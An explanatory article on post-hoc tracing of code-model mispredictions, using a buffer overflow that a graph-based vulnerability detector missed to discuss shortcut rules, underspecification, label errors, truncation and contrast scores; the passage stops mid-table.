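# Explaining Why a Code Model Made a Wrong Prediction

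## Code models and their wrong predictions

A code model is a machine-learning model whose input or output is source code. Some code models estimate whether an attacker could exploit a function. Others suggest method names, detect where the wrong variable has been used, or write whole programs from a request in English. All of them make mistakes, and the output alone rarely shows why. A compiler that rejects a program points to a line and a rule of the language, but a neural network returns only a label or a string of code, and whatever rule produced it is encoded in thousands or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Post-hoc prediction traceability means tracing a wrong output back to its source after the model has been built and has made the prediction.

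The code models that most programmers use in 2026 are large language models, often running as agents that edit files, run the tests and try again. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) treats such agents as members of a software team alongside people, and *Between the Commits* (2026) documents a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude, Anthropic's language model, built with no human-written code or tests. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counts 484,366 issues that AI-authored commits introduced across 3,946 repositories, including 28,931 correctness issues and 22,687 security issues. These figures come from static analysers, programs that check code without running it, so the counts include some false alarms.

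### Four tasks

Vulnerability detection models usually classify each function as vulnerable or not. In *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) labeled every function in their data 1 for vulnerable or 0 for not, and trained a network to output a number between 0 and 1 for unseen functions. The labeling took about 600 hours of manual work on four C projects, including the Linux kernel. Such a label applies to the whole function and does not identify the faulty line.

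Method-naming models predict a name rather than a verdict on the code. In *code2vec*, Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained a model on 14 million methods to take a method's body and return a probability for each name in its vocabulary. For a body that copies an array back to front, `reverseArray` gets 77.34 percent and `copyArray` 0.74 percent. Whether a name is wrong is partly a matter of taste, and `reverse` would have done as well. *Towards Demystifying Dimensions of Source Code Embeddings* (2020) reports that the same model named a tiny method `swap` with a probability of 95.47 percent, and counts the answer as correct. Most programmers would also call the method `swap`, even though it exchanges only copies of two integers and leaves the caller's variables unchanged.

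Variable misuse is a kind of bug that compilers don't catch. Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi (2017), in *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs*, found one in RavenDB, an open-source database. A test fetched two objects, `clazz` and `first`, then checked twice that `clazz` was not null. The second check should have been on `first`, but both variables have the same type, so the code compiled. Their model blanks out one use of a variable, scores each type-correct variable in the gap and picks the one with the highest score. It chose the original variable 85.5 percent of the time, a good result for 2017. The original is not always the only right choice, since two variables can refer to the same value.

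Code generation runs the other way, from a description to a program. *Position* (2025) argues that coding systems should justify the programs they write, and likens these systems to compilers that take English as their source language. The comparison is loose, because a compiler translates by written rules, while a language model predicts tokens, the small pieces (a keyword, a bracket, part of a name) into which software splits the text. Given the request and the code so far, the model returns a next-token distribution, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token, appends it and runs the model again. A program of 200 tokens therefore results from 200 predictions, and a fault in the program may not come from any single one.

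### What the model receives

A code model can receive the same line of C in different forms. The simplest is the sequence of tokens in reading order. Some early vulnerability detectors turned each token into a row of numbers and processed the resulting grid with a network built for image recognition.

A syntax tree divides a function into statements, the statements into expressions, and the expressions into single tokens at the leaves. Alon and colleagues' model takes as input paths that go up from one leaf of this tree and down to another. The tree shows the code's structure but little about what happens when the program runs, so researchers add more links. A control-flow graph connects each statement to those that may execute next, with a fork at every `if`. A data-flow graph connects each place where a variable receives a value to the places that use that value. A code property graph is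 roughly the tree combined with both kinds of flow, and many vulnerability detectors from around 2020 took it as input.

These choices limit what a model can learn. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work with hand-written search patterns, in which patterns that used only the syntax tree could find only insecure arguments. Adding control flow let the patterns also find resource leaks and some cases of memory used after its release, and adding data flow as well let them describe most types of vulnerability. The choices also limit what an explanation can identify, which may be a token, a path through a tree, or a node or edge, depending on the model.

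### Scores and errors

Just before its final answer, a classifier or language model holds one raw number for each possible answer, which may be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. This number is the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The vulnerability detector in *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (Sestili, Snavely and VanHoudnos, 2018) ends this way, with two logits, one for each class. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For `reverseArray` and `copyArray` above, it is ln(77.34 / 0.74), or about 4.65. Logits help trace an error because they show how far the wrong answer was ahead, which can't be seen from the label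 alone. Allamanis and colleagues' variable-misuse model compares raw scores without converting them to probabilities.

A detector that answers yes or no can make two kinds of error. It can flag sound code as vulnerable (a false positive), which wears out the developers who have to sift through the warnings, or pass vulnerable code (a false negative), which leaves the vulnerability in the product. Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, TP / (TP + FP), and recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. *Learning to map source code to software vulnerability using code-as-a-graph* (Suneja, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Clang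 compiler's static analyser had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.74 on a set of small artificial programs. Almost everything it flagged was a bug, but it missed about a quarter of the bugs. The paper's own graph network reached 0.99 on both measures.

### An overflow that the model missed

That network, with its near-perfect score, is the one that fails in a case small enough to check by hand. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, a study from IBM Research on how far a program can shrink before a model's answer changes, print two versions of a few lines of C. The longer version, with comments added, is this:

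```
int a = 93;      // the index
char arr[55];    // elements 0 to 54
arr[a] = 'X';    // writes to element 93
a = 43;          // only in the longer version
return 0;
```

Without the fourth line, the network labels the code buggy. With it, the network answers non-buggy.

The first answer is right, and the second is a false negative. An array of 55 characters has elements numbered 0 to 54. When the third line runs, `a` is 93, so the program writes an X 39 places past the last element, which is a buffer overflow. Changing `a` to 43 afterwards does not undo the write, so both versions contain the same overflow.

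But 43 is a legal index, and the program would have been safe if `a = 43;` had been one line higher. The network therefore gave the correct answer for a program with the same statements in a different order. The input did contain information about the order, since a code property graph has a data-flow edge to the write from `a = 93` but not from `a = 43`, whose value never reaches the write.

Suneja and colleagues first tried real code, using the Draper dataset, which draws partly on Debian and GitHub projects. Their network's F1 score was 0.5, and when they read the misclassified functions themselves, they found it hard to say which were vulnerable. Some of the apparent errors may have been errors in Draper's labels, which started out as the output of static analysers. The team then turned to simpler data to look for the reasons behind mistakes. The example comes from s-bAbI, the artificial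 dataset of Sestili and colleagues, in which a generator writes short C programs and labels every write to an array as safe or unsafe. These labels also need checking, because one sentence of Sestili and colleagues' definition counts an index equal to the array's length as safe, which is wrong in C. This doesn't affect the example, because its two values, 93 and 55, are far apart.

### The call for traceability

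*Towards Reliable AI for Source Code Understanding*, presented at the 2021 ACM Symposium on Cloud Computing, reports "certain peculiarities" in black-box code models and argues for verifying their reliability before they replace traditional code analysis. It sets out a research programme that sorts reliability problems by the stage at which they arise (data collection, model training or prediction analysis) and calls on researchers to ensure credibility, accountability and traceability.

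Explaining a wrong prediction belongs to the last of these stages, but the cause may well lie in an earlier one. *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later divided the process into four stages: data collection and labelling, system design and learning, performance evaluation, and deployment and maintenance. Deployment deserves its own stage because a model in use receives code that nobody had in mind when assembling the training set.

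Research on explanation has lagged behind the shift towards generated code. *A Systematic Literature Review on Explainability for Machine/Deep Learning-based Software Engineering Research* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 studies from 2012 to 2024. Nineteen dealt with predicting defects and fourteen with detecting vulnerabilities, compared with seven on program synthesis, which includes code generation. Much of what researchers know about tracing errors comes from classifiers like the IBM network, and it is unclear how much of this applies to a language model that writes a whole program.

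### What an explanation can point to

Cao and colleagues separate local from global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, such as the non-buggy label on the five lines above. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many inputs. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) give a global explanation in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*. They compared the programs that their models classified correctly with those that they got wrong, and found that the models were wrong more often on longer and more complex code. This finding is useful, but it doesn't help explain the wrong prediction in the example, which is a very short program.

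Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* that a model's errors may come from unbalanced training data, an inadequate internal component or overfitting to specific features. An explanation can accordingly point to the input, the computation inside the network or the training data, and each would explain the missed overflow differently.

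The added line changed the prediction, since nothing else in the input changed. But the line introduced several features, any of which could have been responsible: the number 43, a second assignment to the index, one more statement, and a write that no longer comes directly before the `return`. The variable's name probably wasn't responsible, because the original IBM pipeline replaces every identifier with the same token, `ID`, and uses the graph's edges to distinguish variables, although the group kept the names in its later experiments.

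Explaining the error also requires finding out how the network turned those features into a lower score for "buggy". Suneja and colleagues' network gives each node of the graph a list of numbers and lets neighbouring nodes exchange information along the edges for five rounds. A last layer then computes how strongly each node indicates a vulnerable or a healthy function, and the network combines these values into one. An extra statement adds nodes, and each contributes a value to the total. The node for the write could therefore still have indicated the overflow but been outweighed by the new nodes. Alternatively, the new assignment could have changed the numbers in the write's own node. Both cases produce the label "non-buggy", so telling them apart requires examining the intermediate values.

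The training data offer another possible explanation. Sestili and colleagues write that every program from their generator contains a conditional, a loop or a variable with a random value. The example as printed has none of these, so someone probably shortened it or wrote it by hand. They also write that the generator sets the index exactly once when the safety of a write does not depend on control flow. The added line sets it a second time. The network may never have trained on a program in which an index changes after its last use, in which case it had no chance to learn that such a change is harmless. If that is the cause, the easiest fix to try is training on a few thousand generated programs with an extra assignment to the index after the write.

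## What a wrong prediction can reveal about the rule a model learned

A gap of this kind in the training data doesn't necessarily lower a model's test score, since the test programs usually come from the same source and have the same gap. The builders of an overflow detector intend it to flag a write if the index is outside the array at that moment, but training rewards any rule whose outputs match the labels. The learned rule is the relation between input and output that results from training. It may rely on a shortcut, a feature that is correlated with the correct answer in the training data but doesn't determine it.

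When a model classifies a function correctly, it may have used the intended rule or any shortcut that gives the same answer for that function. If it gets the function wrong, the learned rule differs from the intended one there, and the error is also evidence against every other rule that would have given the right answer. An engineer who can find the feature that drove the error can rule out more candidates.

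One wrong prediction can be stronger evidence about the rule a model learned than a hundred correct ones. If a shortcut agrees with the intended rule on 99 percent of test functions, a model that follows the shortcut gets a random function right with probability 0.99, while a model that follows the intended rule always gets it right. One correct prediction therefore favours the intended rule over the shortcut by a factor of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and a hundred in a row favour it by only 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. One error on a correctly labelled function rules out the intended rule as a full description of the model. It doesn't establish that the model follows this shortcut, because other shortcuts may fail on the same function.

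### Four candidate rules for the missed overflow

In the running example, the graph network flags a write to element 93 of a 55-character array, but not once `a = 43;` follows it. Here are four rules that the network might have learned:

- Rule 0 (the intended rule): compare the index's value at the write with the array size.
- Rule 1: compare the last value assigned to the index with the array size.
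- Rule 2: compare as in rule 0, but treat any second assignment to the index as a fix.
- Rule 3: treat longer programs as safe, with the cut-off here between four statements and five.

Each added line in the table comes directly after the write. All four programs contain the same overflow, so "buggy" is always the correct answer.

| Program | Rule 0 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
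| Original | buggy | buggy | buggy | buggy | buggy |
| `a = 43;` added | buggy | non-buggy | non-buggy | non-buggy | non-buggy |
| `a = 80;` added | buggy | buggy | non-buggy | non-buggy | no published result |
| `int c = 43;` added | buggy | buggy | buggy | non-buggy | no published result |

The original program does not distinguish between the four rules. The error on `a = 43;` eliminates rule 0 but not the other three. Adding `a = 80;` would distinguish rule 1 from rules 2 and 3, because 80 is also past the end of the array. Adding `int c = 43;` would distinguish rule 3 from the others, because it lengthens the program without changing the index. Suneja and colleagues published only the first two outcomes. The last two rows are a proposed test that someone with access to the network could run.

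The test result could also fit none of the four. If the network flagged the `a = 80;` version and missed the `int c = 43;` version, a better candidate would be a rule that checks whether any variable is assigned a number small enough to fit the array. Rule 1 could be tested further with a program that sets `a` to 43 before the write and to 93 afterwards. The write would be safe, but rule 1 would flag it, while rules 2 and 3 would not.

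The network's near-perfect F1 score counts against some of these candidates. IBM's version of s-bAbI contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe programs, and Suneja and colleagues report a median length of about nine lines. Rule 3 as stated would call nearly all of these programs safe and miss most of the overflows. A weaker version, in which each extra statement lowers the "buggy" score a little, is still possible. The F1 score also counts against Rule 2. Sestili and colleagues describe programs in which one branch of an `if` sets the index to a legal value and the other to an illegal one. Some of those writes are unsafe despite the two assignments.

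Rule 1 is the best guess of the four. In the generator's simpler cases, the program sets the index exactly once, and in the sample program that Sestili and colleagues print, neither index changes after its write. In all such programs, the index's last value is the same as its value at the write, so rules 0 and 1 give the same answer, and a network could follow rule 1 without losing any accuracy on the test. However, the network may well follow something more complicated than any one-line rule.

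### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this situation its name. A training pipeline is underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In their notation, a model f has the expected loss

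R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the program X and its label Y come from the training distribution P, and ℓ measures how bad each prediction is. F* is the set of models whose loss is close to the minimum. Training returns one member of F*, and a test set drawn from P can't show which one. If P contains no program that changes an index after its write, models that follow rule 0 and models that follow rule 1 both belong to F*.

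D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, in which the shortcut improves the model's score on the data. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. If the ink carries information that the rest of the image lacks, the best-scoring model has to use it, and every copy trained on those images will probably share the fault. In an underspecified pipeline, two models that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes, among other things, the starting weights) can learn different shortcuts. The team found underspecification in every application they tried, from image recognition to health records, though none involved code.

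Someone tracing an error can train the same model five times with different seeds. If all five miss the overflow, the data or the architecture probably favours the faulty rule. If only two miss it, the same pipeline can produce models with or without that rule. The ordinary test score won't help to pick the better copies. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained sets of image models under a constraint that forced them to compute different functions, and concluded that, without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

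A 2021 experiment by Suneja and colleagues gives a clear example of code models that score similarly but rely on different things. They trained a graph network on s-bAbI twice, changing only the order of the programs, which was random the first time and ran from simplest to most complex the second. Both versions passed 90 percent in accuracy and F1. The group then measured signal-aware recall, which counts a detected vulnerability only if the bug is still present in the minimal code the model needs to make that prediction. The ratio of signal-aware recall to ordinary recall was up to 32 percent higher with the ordered training. The effect didn't appear in the group's two other architectures, and on a dataset of real projects the graph network's ratio rose only 3.5 percent.

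The gap was larger when the group changed the training data. Using Juliet, a suite of artificial programs for testing static analysers, they added increasing numbers of simplified programs to the training set. All seven resulting networks had an F1 score of 99.9, but their signal-aware recall ranged from 12.8 to 61.8 percent. The training sets differed, so this isn't underspecification in the strict sense. A more lenient check for the bug narrows the range to between 48.4 and 74.8 percent, but F1 still gives no basis for choosing among the seven networks.

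Sometimes the training data seem to determine which shortcut a model learns. In their earlier study, Suneja and colleagues trained three architectures on s-bAbI, and each reached a signal-aware recall of about 60 percent. The functions behind those figures overlapped by 91 percent across the three networks. The overlap should have been far smaller if each network had learned its own shortcut independently, so this looks more like a structural failure. Some of the overlap may come from the procedure that shrinks the programs, since it was the same for all three.

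*Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) compares five vulnerability detectors feature by feature. The researchers trained all five on the same 366,419 functions from SARD, a large public collection of flawed C and C++ programs and their repaired versions, and then edited the programs. Some edits kept the flaw, such as making a buffer that was already too small one unit smaller. Others removed it, such as making the buffer large enough. A detector that follows the intended rule should change its prediction only when an edit removes the flaw. On average, the five detectors changed their predictions after only about 2 percent of the edits that kept the flaw, but they also kept their predictions after about 84 percent of the edits that removed it.

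The averages hide large differences. This table gives the percentage of flaw-removing edits after which each detector changed its verdict, as it should have:

| Flaw removed | DeepWukong | ReVeal | DeepDFA | LineVul | SySeVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-by-one error | 5.3 | 19.5 | 48.8 | 0 | 20.6 |
| Memory freed twice | 0 | 31.0 | 16.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Call to a risky read function | 100 | 0 | 22.2 | 0 | 100 |

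LineVul never changed its prediction in any of the ten categories. SySeVR's score of 91.7 is misleadingly high, because the model also changed its prediction after 36 percent of the edits that left the double free in place.

Das and colleagues traced one shortcut to a quirk of the dataset. In 326 SARD files they found a condition that can never hold, such as `if(5!=5)`, which the dataset's makers had often used to repair a flaw. Graph-based detectors may have learned to treat such conditions as a sign of a repair. When the team put `if(0==1) return;` at the start of every function, which doesn't affect the flaw, DeepWukong's recall fell by 29 percent and ReVeal's by 21 percent. DeepDFA's recall hardly changed, because DeepDFA receives only data flow, which the new line doesn't alter. The team did not match the detectors on accuracy beforehand, so the results show that detectors can learn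 different rules from the same dataset, but not that detectors with equal scores can have learned different rules.

*UntrustVul* (2025) comes closer to the stronger finding. It reports retraining three pre-trained code models on programs with irrelevant lines inserted as dead code, to discourage the models from relying on such lines. Detection improved by 3 percent on code from the same projects and by 45 percent on code from other projects. Testing only on the same projects would have shown little benefit from retraining.

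A poor result on a new benchmark is harder to interpret. *Security Is Relative* (2026) recounts that some detectors fell from F1 scores above 0.60 to below 0.05 on PrimeVul, a stricter benchmark, and infers that they had learned surface features. The same passage attributes the earlier scores to leaked test data and wrong labels. A model that had memorised leaked functions would also score far lower on new ones, so the fall alone doesn't show which rule the detectors learned. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) gives more specific evidence. It describes individual tokens that triggered abnormal predictions in code language models, although no attacker had planted them, and suggests that the models learned these tokens as shortcuts from clean but biased data.

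### Errors with other causes

We can infer a model's rule from a wrong answer only if a stable rule produced that answer, which isn't always the case. If a detector's two logits differ by 0.04, the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, and almost any edit could swap them. Suneja and colleagues reported the network's labels for the running example without its scores, so we can't tell whether `a = 43;` changed a confident prediction or a very close one. Repeating the edit in a few hundred programs would help distinguish the two. A network that follows rule 1 should miss the overflow whenever the last value is legal and catch it whenever the last value is illegal, while noise near the decision boundary would show no such pattern.

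Missing information can also make a good rule fail. A detector that receives a single function can't determine whether the calling code has already checked the length. In code generation, the request itself is often incomplete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests how language models handle incomplete task descriptions on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks. For between 50.3 and 73.0 percent of the incomplete tasks, all ten programs that a model generated behaved alike. The models often missed the intended reading, and the agreement among the programs didn't reveal that the description was incomplete. An error of this kind shows which reading a model defaults to, but it isn't evidence that the model would mishandle a complete request. Missing information doesn't explain the error in the running example, because the five lines contain everything needed to find the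 overflow.

An error caused by limited capacity can be hard to distinguish from one caused by a wrong rule. *DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal numbers of small code models to measure how much of a program's syntax those numbers preserve. The models captured abstract patterns useful for their tasks but only part of the language's syntax. Adding parameters helped up to a point but also led to overfitting.

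Arithmetic may be a bottleneck for overflow detection in particular. The network that Sestili and colleagues tested received each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 93 is larger than 55. The index and the array size could each take a hundred values, which makes 10,000 pairs to get right. Sestili and colleagues found that their network needed an exhaustive amount of training data, and called for methods that can do arithmetic. A network that has memorised most of the pairs will fail on the rest, and those failures would look random to anyone searching for a shortcut.

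A model may be able to apply the right rule and still fail to do so. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a language model that lost the link between a helper function's return value and the assertion that depended on it, and so predicted the wrong output. After training had finished, the researchers adjusted the model's attention, the weights that set how much it draws on each part of the input, and the model then predicted the output correctly. It had evidently learned enough for the task, and the error arose in how it processed that input.

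### What correct predictions can show

Correct predictions can also help reveal the rule a model learned. The IBM method for measuring signal-aware recall starts from functions that a model has correctly flagged and shrinks them, and Das and colleagues also started from flawed programs and altered them. If a detector still outputs "vulnerable" after the flaw is gone, the researchers have deliberately produced a wrong prediction. A correct prediction can be just as useful as a wrong one if the candidate rules disagree about the input. If the graph network flagged the `a = 80;` version of the running example, it would be right, and that prediction would eliminate rules 2 and 3.

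So the evidence comes from inputs on which the candidate rules disagree, whether or not the model gets them right. The case for studying naturally occurring errors is mostly practical, since researchers can find them without first guessing the shortcut, whereas Das and colleagues could test only the features on their list. One error is usually consistent with several rules, but a collection of errors can reveal a common condition. *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models using Rule Induction* (2021) describes a way to find such conditions automatically.

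This approach works worst when the test score is highest, because the model makes almost no mistakes to study. The Juliet network with a signal-aware recall of 12.8 percent had an ordinary recall of 99.9 percent, so it missed only about one vulnerable function in a thousand on the test set.

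## Confirming the error and stating the question

When a detector disagrees with the dataset on one function in a thousand, a few wrong labels can account for most of the disagreements. An explanation method won't reveal this, because it returns scores or highlighted lines for any prediction, right or wrong. An engineer who starts there may spend a day explaining a correct prediction. It is better to first confirm that the error recurs and check what input the model received, because the label and the context are hard to judge without knowing that input.

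### Reproducing the prediction

The engineer reruns the same input through the same model and compares both the answer and the scores with the originals. This is easy for a small classifier with saved weights, but a commercial language model's product name may not be enough to identify the exact model. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models in security and found that 53 did not give enough detail to do so. In its tests, one dated version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed a secret key in 4.6 percent of attack attempts, and another did so in 16.1 percent. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, can matter even more. One release of CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 18 percent of attempts without quantization and in 70 percent at 2 bits. These tests did not involve finding bugs, but a misprediction could also depend on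 the model's version.

Sampling is another source of variation. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so a faulty program may be the only failure in twenty tries. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the token with the highest score, but some variation remains. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models this way under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the standard deviation of accuracy reached 2.3 percentage points with the common 16-bit format BF16, but never exceeded 0.4 with 32-bit arithmetic. Because of rounding, the order in which a GPU adds numbers affects the last digits of the result, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent,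 and in another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64.

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that on a shared server, other people's requests in the same batch can affect the result. Users can't control this, so the best precaution is to save the exact input, model version, precision, batch size, random seed and scores along with the error.

### What the model received

LineVul, one of the five detectors that Das and colleagues compared, is built on a language model that accepts only the first 512 tokens of a function. Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski (*Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction*, 2025) examined the 118 vulnerable functions that LineVul missed in the test set of BigVul, a large collection of C and C++ functions. They identified the token limit as the main cause and reported that 69 percent of BigVul's vulnerable lines lie beyond it. A replacement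 model that accepts 1,024 tokens raised recall from 88 to 93 percent.

Al Debeyan and colleagues credit an explanation method with this discovery, but counting tokens would have been enough to find the limit. The gain also disappeared on a cleaned version of the dataset, where recall was 94 percent with the longer input and 95 percent with the shorter one. The cleaning removed all comments, which may have been pushing vulnerable lines past the limit.

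Truncation affects other datasets too. Evertz and colleagues found that 42 percent of the vulnerable functions in Devign, 52 percent in DiverseVul and 65 percent in PrimeVul are longer than 512 tokens. Even a limit of 2,048 tokens would truncate 23 percent of the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul. Sometimes the dataset entry is already incomplete. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a BigVul entry that contains only 23 lines of a 129-line function. The invalid memory access is in the missing part, so a model that predicts "non-vulnerable" is right about the code it received.

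To check for this, the engineer can convert the model's token numbers back into text and search for the line that matters. For a graph network, the engineer can list the nodes and edges and look for the write and the data-flow edge that leads to it. Either check also shows what preprocessing removed. If it turned every identifier into `ID`, as in the original IBM pipeline, there is no point in testing new variable names. If it replaced every number with one token, the 93 and the 43 in the running example would be the same input to the model, and no learned rule could distinguish a legal index from an illegal one.

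### Checking the label

Most labels in vulnerability datasets come from commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a vulnerability. A script finds such a commit and labels every function it changed as vulnerable. One such commit in zstd, a compression library, changed four functions, and the BigVul dataset labels all four as vulnerable. Zhang and Chen found only one defect, a missing capacity check in one of the functions. The changes to the other three only added debugging messages.

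Several teams have audited these labels. The table gives the percentage of "vulnerable" labels that each audit upheld:

| Dataset | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25 | 39 | 40 |
| Devign | 24 | 47 | not audited |
| DiverseVul | 60 | 65 | 56 |
| PrimeVul | 86 to 92 | not audited | 92 |

The first column comes from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced PrimeVul. Three annotators voted on 50 functions per dataset, though the BigVul and DiverseVul figures come from an earlier audit with a similar method. PrimeVul's labels were more accurate because the team accepted a function only if it was the only one changed by a security commit, or if the public vulnerability record pointed to it. For *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers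 independently reviewed 100 functions from each of three datasets, which took more than 150 hours. They agreed on 82 percent of the functions before discussing the rest.

The audits differ partly because they define a correct label differently. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found 20 to 71 percent of labels inaccurate in real-world datasets. Devign was at the better end of that range, with about 80 percent of its labels accurate. According to Risse and colleagues, the Croft audit also included functions labelled secure, and it could accept a "vulnerable" label on a function that only calls a vulnerable one. Ding and colleagues rejected the label even when a real vulnerability was spread over several functions. Anyone checking a single error must therefore first decide whether a function that calls faulty code counts as vulnerable.

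Zhang and Chen tested labels by running the code, covering all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. An AI agent rebuilt the old version of each project, wrote an input meant to trigger the defect, and ran it on the code before and after the repair. The agent could overturn a label only if it failed to trigger the defect, showed that the disputed code had run, and explained from the source why that code handled the attack correctly. The audit confirmed 57 percent of the labels, overturned 19 percent and left the rest open. The agent agreed with Risse and colleagues on 77 percent of the BigVul functions that both had decided, the same rate at which two human audits agreed with each other. Each function took about 20 minutes and cost less than two dollars, so the method is practical for checking a single suspicious error.

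Wrong labels also hide errors. When Zhang and Chen scored an unchanged LineVul model against the corrected BigVul labels, its precision fell from 0.91 to 0.47. Some of that drop reflects changes in which functions the test set contains, but many of the predictions previously counted as correct were false positives. A search limited to recorded errors would miss them. Wrong labels can also make correct predictions look like errors. *Security Is Relative* reports that 17 of its detector's 97 false positives pointed to genuine security concerns in supposedly repaired code. In one, from the emulator QEMU, a developer had left a note to detect buffers that are too short, the same problem the detector had flagged.

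A static analyser can help check a label, but it can't prove the label right or wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) sorts 500 confirmed false alarms from CodeQL by cause. In 37 percent, the tool failed to account for a condition or a sanitisation step that made the code safe. The Clang analyser's missed bugs show that code can also be unsafe when an analyser reports nothing. A concrete input that makes the program fail is much better evidence. In code generation, the tests usually serve as the label, so the engineer should check that the failing test is correct.

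### Whether the input is enough

A function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine-learning library, divides by an argument called `num_splits` and crashes if the argument is zero. The function's own code doesn't show whether any caller can pass a zero. Risse and colleagues examined the 151 functions whose "vulnerable" labels they had upheld, and found that every vulnerability depended on context outside the function, usually another function or the arguments. They also examined 90 functions labelled secure, and for 82 of them could invent a calling context that would make the function vulnerable.

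*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) reports a lower figure. A language model judged that 99 of 138 vulnerable functions, or 72 percent, needed evidence from outside the function. The model also received a summary of the confirmed defect, which probably made some functions look easier to decide than they were. Even at this lower rate, missing context is a likely explanation for an error on real code.

The obvious test is to supply the missing code and run the model again. *VULPO* (2025) describes a Linux driver that uses the result of `devm_kasprintf()` without checking whether it is null. The small language model Qwen3-4B consistently classified the driver as safe when given only the calling function, but could identify the missing check when the code of the called functions was added. However, in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), adding called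 functions cut GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy on C code from 75.6 to 51.0 percent. If the error persists, the engineer should therefore try again with only the one outside function that matters.

An error on an undecidable input can still be worth tracing. The useful question is why the model defaults to "non-vulnerable" for such code, rather than why it missed the overflow, since nothing in the input established that there was one. The answer is likely to be a shortcut. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts alone, and it reached an F1 score of 0.86 on BigVul, compared with 0.96 for the best published detector at the time.

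### Copies in the training data

Ding and colleagues searched the training sets for exact copies of vulnerable test functions, ignoring differences in spacing. They found copies of 12.7 percent of these functions in BigVul and 18.9 percent in CVEfixes, another dataset built from repairs. A copy usually helps the model answer correctly. If the model gets a copied function wrong, the training copy may have the opposite label, and the model may have memorised that label. Zhang and Chen found 25,807 distinct function bodies labelled vulnerable across their three datasets, and 2,707 of them also appeared with a non-vulnerable label.

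The engineer can find exact copies by stripping comments and whitespace from every function and comparing the results. Near-copies require a looser comparison, such as the share of short token sequences that two functions have in common. The repaired version of the same function is especially important to find, because it may differ by only one line and has the opposite label. The engineer can then correct or remove any suspicious copy and retrain with a few seeds to see whether it caused the error.

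This search is rarely possible for a large language model, because its training data are usually secret. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of 100 PrimeVul functions, and none of the models completed any function correctly. This is only weak evidence that the functions were absent from the training data, since a model can learn from a function without being able to reproduce it. *JavaVulBench* (2026) instead separates vulnerabilities published before a model's training cutoff from later ones. The four strongest commercial models did better on the later ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they were relying on memorisation.

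### The contrast score

Once an error has passed these checks, the next step is to say exactly what needs explaining. The question "Why did the network answer non-buggy?" does not specify the alternative to that answer. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows that the explanation of a single prediction can depend on the alternative. The language model GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". The word "dog" contributed to the choice of "barking" over "crying", while "stop" contributed to the choice of "barking" over "walking".

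For a misprediction, the natural alternative is the correct answer. The contrast score is the model's logit for the wrong answer minus its logit for the correct one:

Δ = z(wrong) − z(correct)

*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to study language-model failures. The difference is positive when the wrong answer has the higher logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network in the running example gave "non-buggy" a logit of 2.0 and "buggy" a logit of 1.2. The table shows what might happen if an engineer removed feature A or feature B from the program.

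| Input | Non-buggy | Buggy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Without A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Without B | 2.0 | 2.2 | −0.2 |

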